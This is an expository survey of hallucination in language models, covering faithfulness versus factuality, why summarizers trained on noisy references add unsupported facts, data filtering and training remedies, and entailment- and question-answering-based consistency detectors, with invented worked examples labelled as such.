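# Hallucination in large language models and factual consistency with the input

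## What it means for generated text to be supported by its input

Large language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People often give them a text to work from, such as an article to summarize, a meeting transcript to turn into minutes, or a contract to answer questions about. Sometimes the output contains a statement that the supplied text does not support, which researchers call hallucination. The word came from computer vision, where it had a favourable sense, such as filling in detail in a low-resolution image, as Ji, Lee and colleagues note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), researchers in machine translation then used it for translations unrelated to the original sentence, and researchers in summarization used it for claims that the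 document did not support. As models improved, many authors extended the word to any false statement a model makes, including wrong answers from memory when no document was supplied.

In the narrower sense, hallucination concerns how the output relates to its *source*, the input it should rest on. The source may be an article, a dialogue, or, in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), passages that a search step fetches and gives to the model. *Unsupported content* is any span of the output that the source neither states nor implies, and "hallucination" without further qualification means unsupported content. An output is *faithful*, or factually consistent, if the source supports every claim in it.

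Take an invented news item:

> A fire closed the main library in Bergen, Norway, on Monday. Firefighters put it out within two hours, and nobody was hurt. The library expects to reopen in March.

Suppose all of it is accurate. A model asked for a one-sentence summary might return any of these:

| Output | Checked against the source | Checked against the world |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen's main library expects to stay shut until March after a fire. | supported | true |
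| A fire at Bergen's main library injured two people. | contradicted: an intrinsic hallucination | false |
| A fire closed the main library in Bergen, Norway's second-largest city. | absent: an extrinsic hallucination | true |
| A fire closed the main library in Bergen, the capital of Norway. | absent: an extrinsic hallucination | false |

*Intrinsic* hallucination misstates what the source contains, and *extrinsic* hallucination adds what it does not contain. *Factuality* is truth about the world, whether or not the source mentions the matter, so the remark about Norway's second-largest city is factual but unfaithful. The words "stay shut" do not appear in the item, but anyone who read it would conclude as much. Text A *entails* statement B when a reader of A would conclude that B is true. Models that judge entailment are called natural language inference (NLI) models.

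Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two standards into symbols. Let $R$ be a reference text and $c$ a claim in the output, and write $R \models c$ when $R$ gives sufficient evidence for $c$. The output fails on faithfulness if

$$\exists c:\ R \not\models c,$$

and fails on factual correctness if

$$\exists c:\ R \models \neg c\ \text{ or }\ (c \text{ is specific and checkable, and } c \text{ is false}).$$

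Run the library sentences through both tests and the verdicts differ only for Norway's second-largest city. That one case can move the numbers a long way. When Valjakka and colleagues asked the model GPT-5.4 to judge 300 quiz answers for support, it flagged 144 that a human annotator, judging correctness, had passed. When they asked it about correctness, the figure fell to 40. (Their references were short quiz answers, which leave far more unsaid than an article does, so the gap for summaries is probably smaller.)

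The source can also be wrong. Suppose the news item had called Bergen the capital of Norway. A model's *parametric knowledge*, the information stored in its weights during training, would normally include the fact that the capital is Oslo. A disagreement between the source and this stored knowledge is a *knowledge conflict*. A summary that repeats the mistake is faithful, while one that silently changes Bergen to Oslo is a hallucination, even if the correction is helpful. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) likewise count "water is odorless" as a hallucination when the source passage states that water has a smell.

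Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state which source of truth takes precedence when sources conflict. Under their definition, a claim must be false to count as a hallucination, and "unknown" is a separate verdict. Whether an extrinsic addition counts therefore depends on whether the evaluator treats the source as a complete account of events. Liu and colleagues treat it as complete in their worked example of summarization.

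### How a model writes

A model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a source $x$ and an output $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the probability of the whole output is a product of single steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added. After "the main library in Bergen,", both "Norway's second-largest city" and "the capital of Norway" would continue the sentence grammatically. The source affects the probability of each phrase because it is part of the input, but nothing in the calculation checks whether the source entails either one. Generated text therefore tends to be supported by the source only to the extent that training has made supported continuations more likely.

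Training optimizes for a goal related to faithfulness but different from it. A summarizer learns to reproduce *reference summaries*, which are written by humans and often also used to score its output. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that making the reference summary probable, word by word, does not necessarily reward faithfulness. General pretraining on large collections of text has a similar limitation. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that predicting the next token encourages plausible text but does not directly optimize for accuracy to a given document.

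Information travels from the source to the output through *attention*, the central operation of the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each position in the text has a vector, a list of numbers. To update one position, the network computes a query from it, and a key and a value from every position it may consult. It compares the query with each key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

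$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the division keeps the scores from growing too large. A high weight on "March" is how the month could reach the place where the model is about to write a date.

An *encoder-decoder model* uses two networks. The encoder processes the whole source, and its representation of each word can draw on the words to both sides. The decoder generates the output, using one attention step over the output so far and another, called cross-attention, over the encoder's result. A *decoder-only model* such as GPT has no encoder or cross-attention. It treats source and output as one running text and uses a single kind of attention for both. Because attention weights add up to one, the source receives all the weight in cross-attention, while in a decoder-only model it shares the weight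 with the instructions and the output so far. This difference doesn't guarantee that encoder-decoder models are more faithful to the source, because the decoder adds the result of cross-attention to what it has already computed, and later layers may make little use of that result.

### From BART to prompted models

BART, an encoder-decoder model from Facebook AI, became the standard starting point for summarizers around 2020. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, pretrained it on 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web pages. They masked 30% of the tokens in each document by replacing each chosen span with a single blank, shuffled the sentences, and trained the model to reproduce the original. This is an odd way to prepare a model for faithful summarization, because filling blanks means supplying words that the input lacks, though the model can use the surrounding text. The researchers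 then *fine-tuned* the model, updating its weights through further training on pairs of articles and reference summaries.

Unsupported content already appeared in the sample summaries that Lewis and colleagues printed for BART. One attributes research on coral reefs to "a study in the journal Science", though they noted that the source did not support this. In the same passage, they credited BART with correctly completing people's names and inferring that the utility PG&E operates in California.

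After pretraining, developers put later models through *post-training*: instruction tuning on examples of requests and good responses, preference training on judgments of which response is better (as in DPO), and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The user then only writes a prompt. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) gave GPT-4 the words "Generate a summary of the following dialogue snippet" and the dialogue, with no sample summaries and no change to its weights. Such a model has never had to imitate one newspaper's reference summaries, and it has had no training on what this particular user would count as an addition.

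### The dispute over true additions

Maynez and colleagues would accept an addition to the source, such as "Norway's second-largest city", if it made the summary better and if everything in the summary were factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. They argue that human summarizers also draw on what they know. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to reflect an understanding of that audience. They acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this, and most of the additions they found in machine summaries were false.

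*TRUE* (2022), which standardized a set of test collections for consistency checkers, takes the strict view that a text must be faithful to its grounding text regardless of what is true in the real world. One reason it gives is that the "real world" is subjective and depends on a person's knowledge, values and beliefs. This reason is weak for a fact like the population of Bergen. Ji and colleagues give a better reason, that nobody can verify an addition from the source. A reader who has only the article can't tell that "Norway's second-largest city" is correct and "the capital of Norway" is not.

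Bao and colleagues took an intermediate approach. Their annotators marked a clear hallucination as "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supported it and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome. They marked disputed cases as "questionable". The ranking of models depends on which of these categories are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-best result of ten models, but including questionable and benign ones raised its rate to 84% and dropped it to a tie for seventh. GPT-4o's rate rose from 39% to 66%, but it fell only from first to second. These percentages are well above what ordinary use would produce because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

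Later benchmarks disagree on what counts as support. Jacovi and colleagues fail an entire response if a single informative claim in it lacks grounding in the prompt. *DR³-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, instructs its judge to be lenient and to accept a statement if any part of it has relevant content in the source, or if it is an inference or extension of that content. Read literally, this instruction would allow the description "Norway's second-largest city", and perhaps "the capital of Norway" as well.

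The case for tolerating unsupported additions mostly fails for medical and legal records, because calling an addition true requires another source to check it against. Unlike the size of Bergen, which can be looked up in an encyclopedia, a patient's temperature on Tuesday morning can be checked only against the record. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a project across several Taiwanese hospitals in which a model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers tightened the prompts and required nurses to confirm each note, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable and stopped using the model for vital signs.

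An unsupported addition may be more dangerous when it is plausible. EHRIntelligence, a health-technology news site, reported an example from an article by Goodman, Yi and Morgan, in which a chest X-ray report noted chills and a dry cough, and the model's summary added "fever". Because fever fits those symptoms, the added word could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia. Even if the patient did have a fever, the summary would wrongly imply that someone had recorded it. Ferracane and colleagues say that the seriousness of such guesses depends on the setting. Guessing from a chat that two speakers are parents of the same child does little harm, but guessing from talk of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes is more serious.

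A low hallucination rate per sentence can mean a much higher rate per document. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from a study of machine-written clinical notes. They found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47%, and deemed 44% of those significant enough to affect diagnosis or management. However, *hallucination rate* usually means the share of outputs with at least one unsupported claim. If 1.47% of sentences contain hallucinations and the errors are independent, a thirty-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 1.47%.

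*DLawBench* (2026), a test of simulated client consultations, counts a claim in the lawyer's memo as fabrication if its basis appears in neither the case facts nor the dialogue. Legal inferences must also start from premises found there, so a memo would fail if it stated that a tenant had a written lease only because most tenants do. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI legal research tools, uses "misgrounded" for answers that misread a cited source or rely on one that doesn't apply. For example, an answer could follow a retrieved ruling exactly and still be useless because the ruling comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

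Ferracane and colleagues found fewer inconsistent summaries from GPT-4 than from fine-tuned models such as BART, although many people believe hallucination got worse when large language models replaced them. Plausible inferences without direct evidence made up about 38% of the large models' errors and 1% of BART's, so not counting these inferences as errors lowers the large models' error count by a larger proportion. The comparison is also hard to interpret because architecture, size, training data and manner of use all changed between BART and GPT-4. It remains unclear whether unsupported content grew with large language models, and the answer may depend on which models are compared.

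## 2017 to 2021: summarizers that learned to add facts from their training data

Before BART, neural summarizers made mistakes that were easy to spot. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives a typical example. A news article reported that Nigeria's newly elected president, Muhammadu Buhari, was confident his administration could thwart criminals. An ordinary encoder-decoder network of the time turned this into confidence that his administration could "destabilize nigeria's economy". "Thwart" is a rare word, and the network often replaced rare words with more common ones. It couldn't write "Buhari" at all, because the name was not in its fixed vocabulary.

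See and colleagues' remedy was the *pointer-generator network*, which can copy words from the source. At each step it computes a number $g$ between 0 and 1, and uses it to mix two ways of choosing the next word $w$:

$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + (1-g)\,C(w)$$

The first term is free generation, where $V(w)$ is the probability of $w$ under the fixed vocabulary. The second term is copying, where $C(w)$ is the total attention weight on the occurrences of $w$ in the source. During training, the average $g$ rose from about 0.30 to 0.53. When the network wrote summaries on its own, the average was 0.17, so it mostly copied. It reproduced whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human references.

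Copying words from the source solved the problem of names and rare words, but the network could still produce a claim that the source did not support. Although See and colleagues found no fabrications in the network's summaries of the Buhari article, in one summary they printed, Buhari plans to fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria". The article places violence in the northeast and corruption in the country as a whole.

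Networks that wrote from tables made similar errors. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) trained several networks to write basketball reports from game statistics. They then used a second model to extract claims from the reports (for example, that the Miami Heat scored 95 points) and checked them against the table. About 71% of the extracted claims matched for the best copying network and 47% for a weaker one, compared with 92% for human reports and 99% for a fill-in-the-blanks template. These figures are approximate because *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) later reported a bug in the scoring code. One generated report said the Houston Rockets had won "in front of their home crowd", which nothing in the table supported. Wiseman and colleagues suggested that the network produced the phrase simply because it was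 likely under the language model.

They also tried a larger collection of reports written by fans, but set it aside because every network did very badly on it. They noted that many of the reports discussed things that weren't in the statistics. In hindsight, this was an early sign of what would go wrong in summarization.

### Two news datasets

Most summarization research of the period used one of two datasets. CNN/DailyMail, which See and colleagues used, has about 287,000 training articles, each with a summary of three or four sentences. This dataset favours copying, and taking the first three sentences of an article as its summary scored slightly higher than the pointer-generator network on ROUGE. ROUGE, the standard measure, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the reference summary.

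In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) wanted a task that a model could not solve by copying from the source. They built the XSum dataset from 226,711 BBC articles, using the introductory sentence of each article as the reference summary and the rest as the source. In XSum, 36% of the words in the reference summaries do not occur in the source, about twice the share in CNN/DailyMail.

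An example from Narayan and colleagues shows the difficulty. The reference summary reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child while making an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The source begins, "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach", where "the incident" refers to the sentence that the dataset has removed. A journalist who has given a first name, a year or a place in the opening sentence has no reason to repeat it, so removing that sentence can remove the only mention of a fact.

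### The first large count

Maynez and colleagues randomly selected 500 XSum articles and collected the BBC reference summary and one summary from each of four systems for every article. Three trained annotators marked every unsupported span in all 2,500 summaries as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common, so the rates are somewhat conservative.

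| Summaries from | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer, pretrained as BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC reference | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and named Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. The pointer-generator network's summary stated that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, so the first name probably came from other articles in the training data. The summary from the transformer without pretraining wrongly described Khan as a former mayor. The pretrained transformer's summary correctly stated that Goldsmith "has been chosen to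 contest the London mayoral election".

The annotators then checked the hallucinated machine summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. In their full results, the share was just under 90% for the pretrained model and between 93% and 97% for the other three models. However, annotators judged each summary as a whole, and it counted as factual only if all three annotators said it was. A summary that added a correct year and a wrong name would have counted as wrong, so the share of individual additions that were false is probably lower.

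Pretraining helped slightly. The two transformers had the same design, and starting from BERT's weights lowered the hallucination rate from 79.3% to 73.1% and roughly doubled the share of summaries whose extrinsic additions were true, from 3.4% to 6.6%.

Maynez and colleagues also fine-tuned a decoder-only model, GPT-2, on XSum. Its summary of the Goldsmith article included an invented "Zac Goldwin" who was seeking to become Labour's candidate. They left GPT-2 out of the human evaluation because its ROUGE score was poor (21.8, against 38.4 for the pretrained transformer), so the study has no human ratings for comparing encoder-decoder and decoder-only models.

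BART was not among the systems either. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, evaluated it on 150 articles from each dataset. On XSum, annotators marked extrinsic errors in 58.7% of summaries from BART and 44.0% of those from Pegasus, a newer encoder-decoder model with more pretraining data. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Cao and Wang did not count additions that Wikipedia confirmed.

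### Why training rewarded additions

The human references, shown in the bottom row of the table, had extrinsic content more often than any system's summaries did. The models were imitating summaries that usually contained facts from outside the source, which may explain why they added such facts themselves.

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, explained how models trained on such references learn to add unsupported facts. They classified by hand 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset used to train models to write headlines for news texts, and found that 35% required facts that the text did not contain. One text reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and its headline adds that the upgrade becomes available "Thursday".

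For a source $x$ and a reference $y$, training minimizes the log loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Suppose the reference includes the word "Thursday". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6 to the loss, but at 0.2 it adds only 1.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore makes "Thursday" more likely, even if nothing in the source favours Thursday over Tuesday.

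Now take the average over all the references that might accompany a given text. If $q(y \mid x)$ is how often each one occurs, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x),$$

which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. If a fifth of such headlines name a weekday, a perfectly trained model also gives weekdays a total probability of one fifth. It names a day as often as the journalists did, at least when it samples its output from these probabilities. But the journalists knew which day it was, and the model has only the frequency of each day to go on. This would explain why the systems in the table added content nearly as often as the BBC did and were nearly always wrong.

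Cao and Wang found signs of this guessing in BART's probabilities. BART wrote a summary about "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City", but the source supported neither "Wayne" nor the opponent. BART gave "Wayne", which was correct, a probability of 0.92, and gave the first token of "Manchester City", which was wrong, a probability of 0.10. Only one first name fits a famous player, but many clubs could plausibly have been the opponent.

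A copy mechanism does not stop a summarizer from learning to add facts. If a reference word is missing from the source, the copying term in the formula for See and colleagues' pointer-generator network is zero, so the word can be likely only if $g$, the weight on generating words rather than copying them, is high. In Maynez and colleagues' study, the pointer-generator network had the lowest share of summaries with extrinsic content, but that share was still 63.3%.

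The difference between the two datasets also fits. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, counted how many of the names in the references also appear in the source. The share was 96.5% in CNN/DailyMail and 79% in XSum. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, measured BART's output on both datasets. After fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail, 3.9% of its summaries contained a name or quantity missing from the source, and after fine-tuning on XSum 52.5% did. XSum also demands more rewording, so bad references may not account for the whole difference. (Human ratings from the period of large language models later isolated their effect more directly.)

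Bad references do much less to explain intrinsic errors. Only 7.4% of the BBC references misstated their source, compared with 17% to 20% of the machine summaries, and Maynez and colleagues attributed the difference to the models' weak understanding of the document. An addition also doesn't have to come from a faulty reference for the same article. In an example from *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022), Pegasus named Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent, in a summary of an article that never mentions him. The model had probably picked up the name from other CNN stories.

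### Removing bad pairs

If the references cause the additions, removing the worst ones should help. Nan and colleagues deleted every reference sentence that contained a name missing from the source. XSum references have only one sentence, so each deletion removed the whole pair, and the training set shrank from 203,540 pairs to 135,155. They then fine-tuned BART on both versions. With filtering, the share of names in its summaries that also appeared in the source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, and ROUGE hardly changed. In one example, the model trained on unfiltered data compared coffee drinking in Italy and the Netherlands with that in the UK, which the article never mentions, while the model trained on filtered data left the comparison out.

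This is good evidence that the references were a cause, but it overstates how much filtering them helped. The filter ignored dates and numbers, and Nan and colleagues tested only on articles whose references had passed it. Their measure also checks only whether a name occurs in the source, so a summary that wrongly called Sadiq Khan a former mayor would get a perfect score.

*Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) describes a cleaner experiment, which kept the number of training pairs fixed and changed only the proportion of noisy ones. As that proportion rose, the summaries became less accurate, with fewer factual names by an automatic classifier's count, but their scores on ROUGE, the standard metric of the period, improved. ROUGE presumably rose because the reference summaries used for scoring contained the same kind of additions. By the paper's count, about 150,000 XSum training pairs were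 potentially noisy, more than twice as many as Nan and colleagues removed, probably because Nan and colleagues exempted dates and numbers and accepted partial matches.

Stricter filters can leave too little training data. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) removed every pair that scored in the lowest quarter on any of three automatic consistency checkers, which left 58% of XSum and 54% of CNN/DailyMail. Such losses matter more for languages that have less data to begin with. *mFACE* (2022) used an entailment model to check training summaries in 45 languages, and in 42 of them fewer than half of the summaries passed. Filtering would have left Scottish Gaelic with 557 of its 1,313 pairs.

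Filtering the training data did not always improve consistency. Cao and Wang tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned only on XSum pairs without detected errors. Its ROUGE-L score was 30.4, compared with 37.1 for ordinary BART. Some of that drop would be expected if the model had stopped adding facts, but it also scored slightly lower on an automatic consistency measure.

### Loss truncation

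Kang and Hashimoto's method, *loss truncation*, needs no separate checker. In their Gigaword sample, headlines that required new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for supported ones, so a high loss is a rough sign of a bad reference. The method first trains the model normally on all pairs, because early losses are not very informative. It then tracks the last 10,000 losses and skips every pair whose loss falls in the top fraction $c$. The model still learns fluent wording from the bad pairs in the first phase.

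They also offered a mathematical guarantee. Total variation distance measures how well an ideal judge could tell the model's output from human references, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). Kang and Hashimoto proved that

$$\text{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2,$$

where the KL term measures how badly the model $\hat p$ fits the references that remain, $p_t$. This bound can stay finite even if the model gives some of the dropped references no probability at all, which would make the ordinary log loss infinite. But the main experiments used $c = 0.6$. The last two terms then come to 1.56, and the distance can never exceed 1, so at that setting the bound guarantees nothing. The case for the method has to rest on its results.

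Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article. Headlines from loss truncation averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for human headlines and 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search, the usual way of looking for a high-probability output. A third of the human headlines contained outside facts, which made them easier to beat. The 3.79 also depended on a second step, which generated many headlines and picked one from the most probable tenth. Kang and Hashimoto gave no accuracy rating for truncation without this step, so it is unclear how much each part contributed. The second step also made the output much less varied.

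### Contrastive training and choosing among candidates

Cao and Wang kept all the training pairs and added examples of bad summaries. They made some by swapping names in the references or having BART fill in blanks. The most useful were BART's own summaries in which it had given a name or number a low probability. For good examples they used the reference and a paraphrase made by translating it into German and back. Alongside the ordinary loss, they minimized a *contrastive* loss. For two good summaries $i$ and $j$ of the same article, with vector representations $h_i$ and $h_j$, it is

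$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_i,h_j))}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(\text{sim}(h_i,h_k))},$$

where $k$ runs over the other summaries, good and bad. The loss falls as the good summaries become more alike and move away from the bad ones.

Human judges compared the new summaries with ordinary BART's on 100 XSum articles. They rated the new summaries more consistent with the source in 31% of comparisons, less consistent in 7%, and equally consistent in the rest. The gain was limited, perhaps partly because the good examples were XSum references. Most of these references contain unsupported content, so the method still trained the model to make some of the errors it was meant to remove.

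Other researchers left the models unchanged and chose among several outputs, in some cases by entailment. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes a 2019 attempt by Falke and colleagues, who concluded that ready-made natural language inference (NLI) models transferred poorly to this task. Maynez and colleagues had more success choosing among their four systems' summaries by entailment score. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9%, the pretrained model's rate, to 31.5%, but lowered ROUGE scores.

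Akani and colleagues generated 77 BART summaries of each article, kept those with the smallest share of names and quantities missing from the source, and chose the most probable of these. On XSum, this reduced the share of summaries with at least one such item from 52.5% to 21.5%, but ROUGE-1 dropped by five points. For about one article in five, all 77 summaries contained a name or quantity that was not in the source. Annotators checked only ten articles and found that the share of names used correctly rose from 49% to 62%. Many names that did occur in the source were still used in the wrong role.

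*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that edits finished summaries. It replaces suspicious names and numbers with others of the same type from the source, and a trained classifier picks the best version. The program changed 13% of BART's XSum summaries. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, the share with extrinsic hallucinations fell from 72% to 9%, but the share with intrinsic ones rose from 2% to 29%. The share of faithful summaries still rose from 24% to 60%. The program did worst when the source contained no correct replacement. For example, BART had written that Helmut Kohl died at the age of 87, which was true but missing from the article, and the program changed 87 to 39.

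## Since 2019: measuring whether a text is consistent with its source

Filtering training data, choosing among candidate summaries, and checking whether either method worked all require a way to tell whether a source supports a summary. Human annotation is slow and expensive, and ROUGE can't replace it because ROUGE compares a summary with the reference summary and ignores the source.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) gives a simple example of an error that word overlap misses. Adding "not" after "am" reverses the meaning of "I am writing my paper in Vancouver". With the original sentence as the reference, the altered one still gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.93, because it contains all seven original words and only one extra. ROUGE-1 balances the share of matching words in each sentence, so adding "really" instead of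 "not" would give the same score.

The same thing happened with real summaries. The one in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" became mayor of London scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, while the best system that Maynez and colleagues tested averaged 38.4. They also measured the rank correlation between several automatic scores and their annotators' judgments of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was between 0.16 and 0.20 for the ROUGE variants and 0.19 for BERTScore, which compares word vectors and so gives credit for synonyms. It was higher, at 0.43, for the probability that the source entails the summary.

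### Entailment, one sentence at a time

The first attempts to replace ROUGE with entailment models, the obvious alternative, had poor results. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained one BERT model on a standard entailment dataset and another on a fact-checking dataset, then tested both on 503 sentences from machine summaries. Both had a *balanced accuracy* of about 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

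Balanced accuracy is the average of *sensitivity*, the share of unsupported outputs that a detector flags, and *specificity*, the share of supported outputs that it passes. Researchers prefer it to plain accuracy because many test sets have far more examples of one class than the other. In one widely used set, 91% of the summaries are consistent, so a detector that passed every summary would be 91% accurate without catching any inconsistent ones.

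Kryściński and colleagues attributed the failure partly to a mismatch in the data, since entailment datasets pair short single sentences from other kinds of text. They had no large labelled dataset of summary errors, so they generated one. A program took a sentence from a news article, which the article supports by definition, and paraphrased it by translating it into another language and back. To make inconsistent examples, the program swapped a name or number for another from the same article, changed a pronoun, or added or removed "not". It also duplicated or dropped random words to imitate the summarizers' clumsy output. Their detector, FactCC, was trained on about a million such examples and reached 74%.

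FactCC was mainly good at detecting errors like the ones its designers had programmed. Most of its remaining mistakes involved breaches of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to generate with rules. It did much worse on other researchers' test sets, scoring 58% on XSum summaries.

In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) returned to ordinary entailment models but gave them pairs of sentences instead of whole texts. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence. When they paired that sentence with each article sentence separately, its highest score was 0.04.

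The simpler version of their method splits both texts into sentences and computes $E_{ij}$, the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$. For each of the $N$ summary sentences it keeps the best support found anywhere in the source, then averages:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

This example uses the news item about the library in Bergen and a summary that gets one thing right and one wrong. The scores are invented but typical of what an entailment model would produce.

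| Source sentence | "A fire shut Bergen's main library on Monday." | "The fire injured two people." |
|---|---|---|
| A fire closed the main library in Bergen, Norway, on Monday. | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Firefighters put it out within two hours, and nobody was hurt. | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The library expects to reopen in March. | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| **Maximum** | **0.97** | **0.03** |

The summary's score is the mean of 0.97 and 0.03, which is 0.50. Laban and colleagues classified summaries as consistent or inconsistent using a threshold chosen for each test set from labelled examples. With a threshold of 0.6, this summary would be classified as inconsistent.

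Now suppose the summary had four supported sentences at 0.97 and the same false one. The mean would be 0.78, and the summary would pass with the invented injuries still in it. The maximum causes the opposite problem. "Bergen's main library expects to stay shut until March after a fire" is faithful, but it draws on the first and third source sentences together, and neither entails it alone. Laban and colleagues tried pairing summary sentences with blocks of two neighbouring source sentences, which changed their best result by only 0.3 points. (It wouldn't help here, because the two sentences aren't neighbours.)

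A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with learned weights over the whole distribution of scores. On six test sets it averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version and 62.8% for FactCC. How much splitting the text contributed to these results is less clear than the paper suggests. With a model trained only on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, splitting raised the simpler version from 56% to 70%. Laban and colleagues adopted a better model, also trained on pairs of nearly identical sentences with different facts, and with it the simpler version scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

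### Asking both texts the same questions

In QAGS, a method by Wang, Cho and Lewis, a program picks out names and noun phrases from the summary, and a fine-tuned BART writes questions to which those phrases are the answers. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average word overlap between the paired answers. In their example, a summary of a rugby report says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. When the question is "Who scored their first try of the season?", the answer from the summary is Kevin Sinfield, but the answer from the article is Joel Moon. The mismatch also shows where the error is.

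On CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On XSum its correlation was only 0.17, even though Wang, Cho and Lewis had put the missing opening sentence back into each article. Maynez and colleagues got 0.04 on XSum with a similar method. One of their hallucinated summaries reported the collapse of a coal mine, and the generated question asked what type of mine had collapsed. The answer based on the source was also "coal", so the two answers matched. A question like this checks only the phrase that answers it, and the rest of the sentence is assumed to be true.

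Scores depended heavily on the details of the procedure. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) started from a version that scored 77.5% and changed one component at a time. Asking only about names, of which a summary has about three, lowered the score to 66.4%, and requiring answers to match exactly lowered it to 68.4%. Using a different question-answering model lowered it by less than two points. The best question-writing model was one of the less fluent ones. It produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", which led to the right answer in the article. The more natural "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" did not, probably because it used less of the summary's wording.

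On a slightly relabelled version of Laban and colleagues' test sets, QAFactEval reached 77.8% and SummaC-Conv 74.3%. A combination of the two, tuned on labelled examples from each set, reached 79.5%, so the two methods detected partly different errors. But question answering is slow. Laban and colleagues measured an earlier question-answering method at 23 documents a minute, compared with 433 for SummaC-Conv on the same hardware.

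### Detectors trained on more varied data

AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) works much like SummaC, but it compares each output sentence with source blocks of about 350 tokens. Such a block would hold the whole library item, so a sentence that combines two facts is no longer a problem. AlignScore's classifier was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase.

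Training on more data did not make AlignScore reliable on small details. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a supported sentence, and AlignScore still gave it 0.97 out of 1. When they changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft", the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02. They removed noisy training examples, added new ones with altered names and numbers, and trained a better detector on about a tenth as much data.

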